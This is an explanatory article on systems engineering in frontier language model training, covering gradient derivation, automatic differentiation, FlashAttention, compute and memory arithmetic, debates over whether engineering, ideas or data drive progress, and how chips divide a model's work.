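# Systems engineering in frontier language model research, and how progress is assessed

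## From gradients worked out by hand to training on thousands of chips

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Laboratories train frontier models, the most capable at any given time, on clusters of thousands of specialised chips. Systems engineering is the work of making training, serving and testing run correctly, fast and without interruption on these clusters. It is distinct from choosing a model's design, training objective or data, though the two sometimes overlap.

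Systems engineering has become so important only fairly recently. In the early 2000s, someone with an idea for a neural network usually had to work out its derivatives on paper and then write code for them. Software now does nearly all of that, but running a network at the size of a leading model takes a lot of engineering.

### Parameters, loss and gradients

The model is a function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a program feeds in a passage, compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and computes a single number, the loss, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes slightly. The program then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new text.

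One gradient is short enough to derive in full. Suppose the last layer of the model produces a score zₖ for each of n possible tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / S, where S = exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true token t:

L = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log S

Now differentiate with respect to any one score zₖ. The term log S contributes exp(zₖ)/S, which is just pₖ again. The term −zₜ contributes −1 if k is the true token and nothing otherwise. Write yₖ for the target, 1 for the true token and 0 for the rest, and the result is

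∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − yₖ

or predicted probability minus target. With three tokens scoring 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the second token was the true one, the loss is 1.41 and the gradient is 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090. A step downhill therefore raises the second score and lowers the other two, mostly the first.

The next step is to find the gradients of the parameters that produce the scores. If the last layer computes the scores by multiplying a matrix of parameters W by a list of numbers h from the layer below, then the entry of W that links hᵢ to score k has gradient (pₖ − yₖ)hᵢ. Finding the gradients in the layer below requires the gradient for h, which is another sum involving W. The chain rule gives the gradients for each lower layer in the same way.

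This is why a change of model once meant new calculus. Keep the same network but measure error by half the sum of (pₖ − yₖ)², and the tidy formula becomes

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ[(pₖ − yₖ) − Σⱼ pⱼ(pⱼ − yⱼ)]

Adding a layer in the middle of a network puts a new factor into the gradients of every layer below it. Researchers who worked out gradients by hand had to derive, code and check these changes. A wrong sign might not crash the program, but the model could learn badly. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) called manual differentiation time-consuming and prone to error. In a 2015 workshop paper, quoted on the slides for *Tricks from Deep Learning* by Baydin, Pearlmutter and Siskind, David Duvenaud and Ryan Adams wrote that writing gradients could be illuminating but was often a "time-consuming nuisance that slows down the research process".

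### Automatic differentiation

Gradients can be estimated without calculus by changing each parameter slightly in turn and measuring the change in the loss. With a billion parameters, this takes about a billion runs of the model per training step, and the estimates contain rounding errors. Automatic differentiation avoids both problems. It works because any numerical program can be reduced to a sequence of elementary operations with known derivatives. Neural network training uses a variant called reverse mode.

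Baydin and colleagues illustrate automatic differentiation with a function of five operations. Dropping one term leaves three operations, y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂, which we can evaluate at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5.

1. Run the program forward and keep the intermediate values. The logarithm gives a = 0.693, the multiplication gives b = 10, and the addition gives y = 10.693.
2. Start at the end. The derivative of y with respect to itself is 1.
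3. Go back through the addition. A small change in a or in b changes y by the same amount, so both get derivative 1.
4. Go back through the multiplication. Here x₂ gets 1 × x₁ = 2, and x₁ gets 1 × x₂ = 5.
5. Go back through the logarithm, whose derivative is 1/x₁. This gives x₁ another 0.5.
6. Since x₁ affects y by two routes, add the contributions: 5 + 0.5 = 5.5.

The gradient is (5.5, 2), and one backward pass produced both entries. One pass could also produce a billion entries, as long as the program outputs a single number, as a loss function always does. Baydin and colleagues report that computing a gradient this way is guaranteed to take at most six times as many operations as the original function, and typically takes two to three times as many. In their timing test on a physics formula with 50 variables, the reverse-mode gradient took about twice as long to compute as the formula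 itself, while the nudging method took nearly 29 times as long as the formula.

Step 4 used the values of x₁ and x₂ from the forward run, so the program has to keep such values in memory until the backward pass reaches them. In a large network, these stored values, called activations, take up a lot of space.

Automatic differentiation existed before machine learning adopted it. Seppo Linnainmaa published its reverse mode in 1970, and Bert Speelpenning built the first truly automatic version in 1980. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues popularized backpropagation, the special case for neural networks. Researchers in automatic differentiation and machine learning then mostly ignored each other. In *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning*, Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014) still complained that machine learning practitioners made little use of the available tools.

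A series of free software libraries brought the method into daily research. Theano was the first of the three most relevant here; Al-Rfou, Alain and colleagues (2016), in *Theano*, date its development from 2008, largely at the Université de Montréal. A Theano user wrote the model as a graph of operations. Most operations had their own derivative rule, and the library worked backwards through the graph, applying these rules to build a formula for the gradient. Those who define the terms strictly call this symbolic differentiation, because it produces a formula before any numbers. According to Bastien, Lamblin and colleagues (2012), in *Theano*, users could change a model's equations "without having to derive gradients by hand".

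Google released TensorFlow in 2015. DistBelief, its predecessor inside the company, had been hard to modify even with Google's resources. To add momentum, a simple refinement that accumulates past gradients before each update, engineers had to change the C++ code of the servers that held the parameters. Abadi, Barham and colleagues (2016) acknowledged in *TensorFlow* that most users could not do this. In TensorFlow, users specified layers and a loss, and the library derived the backward pass. They could add a new update rule with a few ordinary operations.

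PyTorch, which followed in 2016, removed the separate graph. It records the operations of a normal Python program as they run, then works backward through the record to compute gradients, so loops and branches need no special treatment. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) reports that 296 submissions to one machine learning conference that year mentioned the library. By then a researcher could try a new architecture in an afternoon without working out any derivatives by hand.

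### Where people still derive gradients by hand

Someone still had to write, once, the derivative rule for each of the library's built-in operations. Engineers still work out the whole backward pass by hand for a few operations that take up much of the training time.

The best-known case is attention, the part of a language model that mixes information between tokens. It compares every token in a text of N tokens with every other, producing an N × N table of scores, S. Softmax turns each row of S into weights, P, which are used to average the rows of a third table, V, to give the output, O. A straightforward implementation on a GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI training) writes S and P to main memory and reads them back. On the A100 chip, main memory moves 1.5 to 2 terabytes a second. The small memory next to the arithmetic units moves about 19 terabytes a second but holds only 192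 kilobytes per processing unit.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, fused the whole computation into one routine that works through the tables block by block in the small memory and never writes them out. The backward pass needs P, which the routine no longer stores, so it recomputes P from its ingredients. It also needs the derivative of softmax. Writing dP for the gradient of the loss with respect to P, and likewise for the others, that is

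dSᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ(dPᵢⱼ − Dᵢ), where Dᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ dPᵢⱼ

This has the same form as the squared-error formula above. Dᵢ is a sum over a whole row of the table, which may not fit in the small memory. But one can show by hand that Dᵢ equals the dot product of row i of dO with row i of O, which have only 64 to 128 entries each, regardless of the text's length. A library that applies standard rules one operation at a time would compute the long sum.

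On a mid-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Dao and colleagues found that the forward and backward passes of standard attention together took 66.6 billion operations, 40.3 gigabytes of memory traffic and 41.7 milliseconds. Their routine did more arithmetic, 75.2 billion operations, but moved only 4.4 gigabytes and finished in 7.3 milliseconds. Its output is mathematically the same, so it shortens training without changing how the model learns.

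Researchers still derive gradients by hand in 2026, but now they do it for speed. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, save one extra number per row in the forward pass to remove a division from the innermost loop of the backward pass. Together with other changes, this made the backward pass of dense attention 10.4 percent faster than the fourth version of FlashAttention on Nvidia's B200 chip. *Stream-CQSA* (2026), which presents a method for computing attention when memory runs out, includes a full chain-rule derivation in an appendix. According to *AVO* (2026), which proposes having AI agents search for further gains, improving code this highly tuned takes deep knowledge of the hardware and a lot of repetitive debugging.

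### Why one chip is not enough

Neural networks were held back by a lack of computing power, not only by the calculus that software libraries later automated. In 1990, when backpropagation was already famous, Jeff Dean, later head of Google's AI research, wrote an undergraduate thesis on training a neural network with 64 processors in parallel. He was convinced that 64 times the computing power would make the difference, but in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) wrote that it took about a million times. Any single machine is still too small for a frontier model.

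Memory is the first constraint. During training a chip has to hold much more than the parameters. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, set out the standard account for a common method that does most arithmetic in 16-bit numbers and updates the parameters with an optimizer called Adam. Each parameter needs:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
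- 4 bytes for a more precise master copy
- 8 bytes for two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares

At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters need 16 terabytes of memory. That requires at least 84 chips with 192 gigabytes each, or 114 H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each.

A trillion parameters is no longer an extreme size for a model. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) lists three models from Chinese laboratories: Kimi K2 at 1 trillion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 1.6 trillion and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. By the same calculation, Kimi K3 would need at least 234 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each.

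The 16 bytes are a convention, and some teams depart from it. The developers of A.X K2 kept the two running averages in 16-bit form but the gradients in 32-bit form, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). More importantly, the sum leaves out activations. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated that these take up about 60 gigabytes for a GPT-2 with only 1.5 billion parameters, processing 32 passages of a thousand tokens at a time. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them during the backward pass cuts that to about 8 gigabytes but requires a third more computation. So 84 chips is a minimum, and it assumes that engineers have found a way to divide the training state among the chips without duplicating it.

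Time is the harder constraint. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, and a simple rule gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The backward pass does two such calculations, one for the gradient of the parameters and one for the gradient passed down to the layer below, which adds 4 FLOP. Researchers still use this estimate, which dates from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

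The word "active" is needed because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family unrelated to Kimi K2, has 376 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables and uses 23.6 billion of them for each token. The memory a model needs depends on its total parameters, while the arithmetic per token depends on how many are active.

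At about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second would need about 7.4 billion seconds, or some 236 years. Ten thousand such chips would need under nine days if no throughput were lost.

The figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second is fair for Nvidia's H100, whose theoretical peak for 16-bit arithmetic is about 10¹⁵. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) gives a utilization of 42.5 percent on 256 of these chips. Utilization is the share of theoretical speed that goes into useful model computation. The newer B200 has a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). At 40 percent of that peak, training on one chip would still take about 105 years, instead of 236.

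The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter and token underestimates computation in two situations. It ignores the computation needed to compare tokens within attention, which is safe for short texts but much less so for texts of a hundred thousand tokens. It also leaves out recomputed activations, which don't count as useful work. A team that recomputes all of them performs roughly 8 FLOP per parameter and token, of which 6 count as useful.

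The nine-day estimate assumes that no speed is lost as chips are added. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) scaled a 220-billion-parameter model from 384 to 12,288 of a supercomputer's processors and kept about 90 percent of the ideal speed. A loss of that size would turn 8.6 days into 9.6. This good result required custom GPU code and a new way of dividing the optimizer's data. Scaling efficiency does not count the hours when a failed part stops the run. Smaller clusters take longer. A.X K2's pretraining occupied 512 B200 chips for about 70 days, which is 98 years of work for one chip.

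### Stages of training, and what counts as engineering

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. The token count in the rule above refers to this stage. Developers measure its success by the pretraining loss, which is the cross-entropy derived earlier, computed on text they kept out of training. This loss is the average penalty for poor prediction, so lower is better.

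Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The gradients work as before, but the model produces the training data, so the cluster has to generate text as well as train on it.

Real training sequences are more complicated than two stages. The developers of the smallest model in *K2-Horizon* pretrained it on about 5 trillion tokens, then "mid-trained" it on about 0.6 trillion more from longer texts. When they then tried reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model's answers lost their variety. They ended up alternating mathematics with coding, two rounds of each, before training separate specialist models in science and instruction-following and merging them.

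Decisions of that kind are about data and training method, while the choice between a mixture of experts and an ordinary network is model design. Getting 12,288 processors to run at 90 percent of ideal speed is systems engineering. So is FlashAttention, which computes exactly what the slower code computed, but it also shows how the categories overlap. It reduced the time and memory needed to process long texts, so Dao and colleagues could train GPT-2 with a longer context, which improved its predictions. That gain could be credited to design, because the context length changed, or to engineering, because the change was hard to make before. Researchers have to settle such cases to divide the credit, and they settle them differently.

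Many people who do this work think systems engineering now matters more than new theory to how good the leading models become. If they are right, much of the measured progress should come from running known methods better, and a group that knows the methods but cannot run them well at scale should fall behind.

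## The claim that engineering drives progress, its rivals, and the arithmetic that links them

Some advocates of engineering say it matters as much as research for progress, and others say it often matters more. Their opponents credit new ideas or better data, and some people who build language models doubt that anyone can divide the credit.

### The case for engineering

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the more modest claim in his 2022 essay *It's time to become an ML engineer* that "great engineers are able to contribute at the same level as great researchers". He argued this because OpenAI was building models with more computation than anyone had used before, and needed people to coordinate the computers, write the software frameworks, serve the finished models to customers quickly and make the whole system manageable for a small team. Engineers with no background in machine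 learning could help from their first day, he wrote, though only about half of those he had seen enter the field succeeded. The essay ends by inviting exceptional engineers to email him about a job, so he was likely to rate their importance generously.

Three years later, an interviewer asked Brockman on stage whether he still believed this. In the transcript published by the conference organiser, AI Engineer (2025), he answers "if not even more true" and gives the example of AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose victory in a 2012 competition set off the current wave of deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky had written fast GPU routines for convolution, the main operation in such a network. Brockman says that others in the lab felt sorry for Krizhevsky because he was using the routines on a dataset that didn't much matter. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI with Brockman, saw that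 they should try them on ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. The resulting network beat systems that drew on some forty years of computer vision research.

Brockman concludes that progress needs both ideas and the engineering to build them. This is a much weaker claim than saying that engineering dominates, and AlexNet would be poor evidence for the stronger claim. Krizhevsky's routines had attracted little interest until somebody chose a better problem and a bigger dataset for them, so people who credit ideas or data could also cite AlexNet as evidence. AlexNet does show that an idea can exist for a long time before the engineering catches up, since convolutional networks dated from the 1980s.

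Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of pretraining, seems to go further than Brockman. According to *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws*, Summify's summary of his 2025 interview with Y Combinator, he considers distributed systems and hardware utilization critical, often more so than breakthroughs in machine learning itself. A hardware fault or a subtle bug can derail months of training.

Another summary, *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws* (2025), describes what this meant in Anthropic's early days. The team wrote its own software for distributed training and its own tools for finding slow spots in programs that ran on many machines. It also worked out how a cloud provider had laid out its data centres, to get more speed from them. On this account, the efficiency let a small company compete with technology giants. Some established laboratories had the people and money to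 do the same, but their researchers were used to independent projects rather than shared infrastructure, and many doubted that larger models would keep improving.

That last detail complicates the case. Anthropic's founders recognised before much of the field did that larger models would keep improving. Some of their early advantage therefore came from a research judgement about how models learn, which gave them reason to do the engineering.

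### The cases for new ideas and for better data

Sutskever, who had the idea in Brockman's AlexNet story, has since become a prominent advocate of new research. He never dismissed engineering, and in a 2022 essay Brockman credits him with saying that AI has two pillars, great engineering and great science that uses it. But in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what was left to scale, and he argued that the balance between the two had changed.

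Sutskever divides the recent past into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. Companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They could put more data and computation into a known recipe and be sure of a better model, whereas researchers asked to discover something might find nothing. But the supply of data is finite, and he does not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He concludes that the field is returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

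Sutskever and the engineers disagree less than one would think from their slogans. He accepts that executing a known recipe at growing scale drove progress for about five years, which supports most of Brockman and Joseph's case about the models of that period. His argument is about what comes next. Brockman told the 2025 conference that "basic research is back" and that algorithms were again close to being the limiting factor. Both men have a stake in the question, since Brockman recruits engineers and Sutskever now runs a company, SSI, that is betting on research.

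Sutskever has two different kinds of idea in mind. One is the value function, a component that estimates during a task whether it is going well. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives any score. A value function could signal after a thousand steps that an approach was hopeless, so the model could learn from the failure without finishing the attempt. Sutskever expects this to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without it.

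The other kind of idea would improve generalization, the ability to apply learning to something new. Sutskever compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every standard technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. If models lack whatever the second student has, more computation may not supply it at any affordable price.

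Some people think the main cause of progress is better training data, which this debate leaves out. Forecasters commonly split progress into computation and a remainder they call algorithmic progress, and on this view much of the remainder comes from better data. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained mostly on web pages with fairly light filtering. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, has a similar architecture, but its developers added large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, and it scores far higher on tests. Laboratories also pay doctors and other specialists to write questions with worked answers, and they build replicas of well-known websites for training models with reinforcement learning.

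The Llama comparison is weaker evidence for the importance of data than it appears. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, so for a dense model of the same size, the newer recipe also used about 18 times as much computation. Developers also choose data that resembles the tests. A model trained on thousands of exam questions will do better on exams, but it may know less than Llama 2 about obscure forum posts that no test covers. Sutskever similarly suspects that researchers take inspiration for reinforcement learning tasks from the tests on which they want to do well. How much data contributes to progress therefore depends partly on whether "capability" means test scores.

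A cleaner comparison would train an old design and a new one, each once on old data and once on new data, with the same amount of computation for each of the four runs. If the new data helped both designs a great deal and the new design helped little on either dataset, the data view would be right, at least at that scale.

### Doubts about dividing the work

Colin Raffel, a machine learning researcher, suspects that it is a mistake to divide language model development into competing approaches. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Raffel, 2025) sorts developers by what they work on: architecture and training objective, pretraining data, post-training (everything done to the model after pretraining), engineering, or the text given to the finished model as input. Raffel caricatures each camp as believing that its own work matters most. In his caricature, the data camp doesn't care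 about clever architectures as long as it can improve the data, the post-training camp thinks it can rescue any base model, and the engineering camp says "scale is all you need".

Raffel thinks that many frontier models come from such semi-isolated teams, and that the arrangement is convenient but probably limits progress. Several of the research questions he wants studied more belong to two camps at once, such as which changes to the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, would make better use of the hardware. His post is a short opinion piece without measurements, but the overlap he describes is real, and Brockman gave an example in the 2025 interview. Chips had idle memory because their balance between memory and arithmetic was wrong for the models people were running. Developers filled that memory with extra parameters and used a mixture of experts to avoid a matching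 increase in arithmetic. By that account, one of the main changes in model design began partly as a way to use spare memory.

In *LLMs are complicated now* (June 2026), Ian Barber, who worked at Meta, describes how engineering determines which ideas get a fair test. He recalls that in 2022 and 2023 language models were clean stacks of identical modules, while Meta's recommendation systems were frighteningly complicated. Language models have since become complicated too, with many variants of attention, selective routing in most parts of the network, and communication between chips in the middle of the model.

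A researcher who wants to replace attention variant A with variant B can tolerate B running 10 percent slower, but not ten times slower. Engineers have already spent months optimizing A, so somebody must at least partly optimize B before anyone can tell whether it is worth exploring. Barber says performance improvements become "load-bearing". He argues that having AI agents write the fast code doesn't remove the problem, because they need a correct and usable version to check their work against. His preferred remedy is software that researchers can recombine easily, such as FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that generates reasonably fast routines for a class of attention variants.

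If Barber is right, a laboratory with weak engineering will reject some good ideas because its implementations are too slow to evaluate. In hindsight, the laboratory would seem to have lacked ideas.

Bugs also blur the boundary between engineering and research. Brockman observed that engineers like to agree on an interface between two parts of a program and then ignore what lies behind it. Researchers resist this because a bug in a training system often makes the model slightly worse without producing an error message. When an experiment fails, the fault may be in the code rather than the idea, so researchers feel responsible for understanding all of the code.

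### What job descriptions show

Piskala (2026) uses evidence from hiring to argue, in *The AI Roles Continuum*, that the line between research and engineering jobs has largely dissolved. He draws on public job descriptions, interview processes and companies' accounts of how they work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. OpenAI's description of a research engineer asks for skills such as improving "a massive-scale distributed machine learning system", and a new research scientist at Meta reported an interview much like one for an ordinary software engineer. This is a position paper supported by quoted examples, so it does not establish how common such jobs are.

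Anthropic's recruiting pages also describe jobs that combine research and engineering. *Shape how AI meets the world* says that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering", and that about half of the technical staff had no earlier machine learning experience. *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* advertises a job on the team that trains the company's production models. The work ranges from debugging faulty hardware and networks to designing experiments that shorten each training step, and includes being on call during model launches. The advertisement says good candidates would want to divide their time "roughly 50/50" between research and engineering.

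Laboratories' strong demand for these skills doesn't show that the skills account for most of what the models can do, because employers advertise for what they lack. A laboratory can learn about a new attention mechanism by reading about it, if the inventors published it, but it needs its own engineers to keep a cluster running for three months without stalling. It would have to hire them even if most of its model's quality came from other people's published ideas.

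Pay is weak evidence for the same reason. The London job offers £250,000 to £435,000 a year, which reflects how few people can do it as well as how much it matters. Testing whether engineering skill causes progress would require comparing models from laboratories with similar budgets but different amounts of that skill. Piskala's six companies all want much the same people, so their hiring doesn't show such a difference.

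### A product that connects the views

Tri Dao, the lead author of FlashAttention, used a simple identity that gives each view a place. Dao (2025), in *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, wrote "intelligence" where this version has "capability":

capability / dollar = (capability / FLOP) × (FLOP / dollar)

He labels capability per FLOP "algorithm & data efficiency" and FLOP per dollar "hardware efficiency". Sutskever's value function and better training data would both raise capability per FLOP, so the identity can't settle the argument between those who credit ideas and those who credit data.

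Hardware efficiency also combines two things, the price of chips and how well engineers use them:

useful FLOP / dollar = (theoretical FLOP / dollar) × utilization

Suppose a chip with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second rents for $2 an hour. One dollar buys half an hour, or 1.8 × 10¹⁸ theoretical FLOP. That yields 5.4 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP at 30 percent utilization and 8.1 × 10¹⁷ at 45 percent. A training run of 3 × 10²⁴ useful FLOP costs about $5.6 million at 30 percent utilization and $3.7 million at 45 percent.

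Meta (2026) splits utilization into two parts when describing how it trains a large model for recommending advertisements. The first is the utilization of a single chip, which depends on the routines that run on the chip and on the precision of the numbers. The second is the share of that utilization that remains when many chips work together, which depends on how engineers divide the work, on the network and on whether every chip has an equal load. The same split works for language models. If each chip alone reaches 50 percent utilization and the cluster keeps 60 percent of that, overall utilization is 30 percent. Raising the share that the cluster keeps to 90 percent gives 45 percent overall, without changing the chips or the code that runs on each one.

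Dao's identity has a weakness: nobody has a natural unit for capability, and doubling the computation does not double what a model can do. Researchers avoid the problem by measuring a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the number of times more computation the old method would need to match the new one. Including the budget then gives

effective computation = dollars × theoretical FLOP per dollar × utilization × compute-equivalent gain

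A new method with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 is worth as much as tripling the compute. The measure works for anything that saves computation, such as the value function as Sutskever describes it. It has no finite value for an idea that lets a model do something the old method could not do with any amount of computation. If the solution to poor generalization is such an idea, compute-equivalent gain cannot measure its importance.

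### What better utilization buys

Raising utilization from 30 to 45 percent gives 1.5 times the useful computation on the same cluster in the same time. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from model size, data and computation, show what that does to pretraining loss. DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla used the form

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, one part due to the model being too small and the other due to there being too little data. DeepMind's researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

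Computation is about 6ND, so with a fixed amount of it a larger model means fewer tokens. The best choice is the point where a slightly larger model gains exactly as much as the lost tokens cost:

αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ

This keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio, so both shrink by the same factor as computation grows. If computation grows by a factor of k, N should grow by k^(β/(α + β)) and D by k^(α/(α + β)). Both terms then shrink by a factor of k^(αβ/(α + β)). With the 2022 exponents, that power is 0.0952/0.62, or 0.154. A 1.5-fold gain in utilization therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 1.5^(−0.154), or 0.94, a reduction of about 6 percent.

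In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the Chinchilla data from a published graph and found a better fit, with exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. With these exponents, the combined power rises to 0.178 and the improvement to about 7 percent.

A 6 percent cut in reducible loss is a modest gain. For a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the 2022 formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.19 on top of an irreducible loss, E, of 1.69, so the cut is only about 0.011. Halving the reducible loss would take about 91 times the computation by the 2022 exponents, or 49 times by the newer ones. Better utilization can't provide that much, because even a cluster at 100 percent utilization would do only 3.3 times the computation of one at 30 percent, enough to lower the reducible loss by 17 to 19 percent.

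A laboratory can instead use the gain to train the same model in two thirds of the time, cutting a 90-day run to 60 days, and run experiments in the freed month. If one of those experiments leads to a better method, the benefit will be counted as an algorithmic gain.

### How the method of counting changes the answer

Suppose a laboratory gets 10 times as much theoretical computation from more and better chips, raises utilization by a factor of 1.5, and develops methods with a compute-equivalent gain of 3. Its effective computation rises by a factor of 10 × 1.5 × 3 = 45.

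The share of the 45-fold gain credited to each source depends on the order in which the sources are counted. If chips come first, they take the total from 1 to 10, utilization takes it to 15, and algorithms take it to 45. Algorithms then account for 30 of the 44 units gained, or 68 percent. If algorithms come first, they take the total only from 1 to 3, which is 2 of the 44 units, or about 5 percent.

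Logarithms remove this problem because they turn a product into a sum. The chips' share is then log 10 / log 45, whatever the order. Another reasonable method is to calculate how much of the final total would disappear without one of the improvements.

| Source of gain | Multiple | Logarithmic share | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 | 60% | 90% |
| Utilization | 1.5 | 11% | 33% |
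| Algorithms | 3 | 29% | 67% |

Chips come first by either method and utilization last. Someone with these numbers could fairly say that engineering played a small part.

The calculation assumes, though, that the laboratory could have used the additional chips without new engineering. Suppose instead that the old software could not spread a model over more chips than the laboratory already had, and that the tenfold gain came entirely from adding chips. With the old software, the larger cluster would have trained no faster than the original one. The new software, which also raised utilization, would have given a 1.5-fold gain on the old cluster and a 15-fold gain on the new one.

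The tenfold gain then needs both the chips and the software. Crediting it to the chips leaves engineering's logarithmic share at 11 percent, while crediting it to the software raises that share to 71 percent. Nothing in the data favours either choice. Splitting the gain equally would give engineering about 41 percent, but that is also a convention. "Engineering dominates" and "engineering is a minor factor" can therefore both be fair descriptions of the same events.

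Tools cause a similar difficulty. Dao's slides compare three ways to write fast GPU code. PyTorch's automatic compiler takes hours or days to learn and reaches roughly 70 to 80 percent of the best speed on routines limited by arithmetic. Triton, a specialised language, takes days to weeks and reaches 80 to 90 percent, while CuTe-DSL gives full speed but takes weeks to months. Dao argues that a better language makes the hardware more efficient and researchers more productive, which leads to better models and algorithms. One piece of engineering thus raises both FLOP per dollar and capability per FLOP.

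Studies that count FLOP hide most of these gains. An analyst typically estimates a model's training compute from its parameters and tokens, then credits algorithms with any improvement that compute doesn't explain. If two laboratories rent identical clusters for 60 days and train models of the same size, one at 30 percent utilization and the other at 45 percent, the second processes 1.5 times as many tokens. The analyst therefore records 1.5 times as much compute, as if the second laboratory had rented more chips.

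Some analysts instead estimate computation from the number of chips, the length of the run, and an assumed utilization. If they assume the same utilization for both laboratories, the computation looks equal, and they mistake the advantage of better engineering for algorithmic progress. Fixing one of the silent bugs that Brockman described also looks like algorithmic progress, since the model improves while the FLOP count stays the same. Controlled experiments that compare methods at equal FLOP exclude utilization by design, and regressions on released models usually count it as part of compute.

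## Evidence from pretraining reports: what running one model across thousands of chips requires

In the last example, extra chips were useless until new software could spread a model over them. Some developers publish reports on how they write such software, how much their chips have to communicate, and what goes wrong over weeks of training. The fullest accounts come from laboratories that release their models' parameters, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about pretraining.

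### Dividing one model among many chips

Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work, and each requires the chips to send each other something different.

In data parallelism, every chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, the text used for one parameter update. The chips then average their gradients. Usually each chip collects and sums one slice of the gradients from all the chips, then sends the result to the others. In total, each chip sends nearly twice the size of the gradient, which is about 28 gigabytes per update for a model with 7 billion parameters and 2-byte gradients. The network between the servers that trained DeepSeek-V3 carries 50 gigabytes a second, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), so the exchange would take just over half a second.

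Copies of the model exchange gradients only once per update, so this exchange tolerates delay well. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings, where a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta's engineers therefore keep each copy of the model inside one building and send only gradients between buildings.

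At 16 bytes per parameter, a full copy of the training state fills an H200 chip at less than 9 billion parameters. To train larger models, engineers shard the state, so each chip permanently stores only a slice of the parameters, gradients and optimizer data. The chips gather a layer's parameters from one another before computing it and discard them afterwards. They gather the parameters again for the backward pass, then sum the gradients, and each chip keeps only its own slice. This requires three transfers the size of the model, compared with two without sharding, so traffic rises by half if all the numbers have the same precision. In a milder version called ZeRO-1, each chip keeps all the parameters and shards only the optimizer's data and the precise master copy, which take up 12 of the 16 bytes.

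Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips, so every chip computes part of every layer. The chips have to combine their partial results before the next layer can start. For one passage of 8,192 tokens, in a model that represents each token by 7,168 two-byte numbers, the combined result is a 117-megabyte table. In the standard arrangement, the chips add up a table of this size four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Engineers normally confine this traffic to the eight chips of one server, where the links are faster than those between servers. In DeepSeek-V3's servers, these links carry 160 gigabytes a second.

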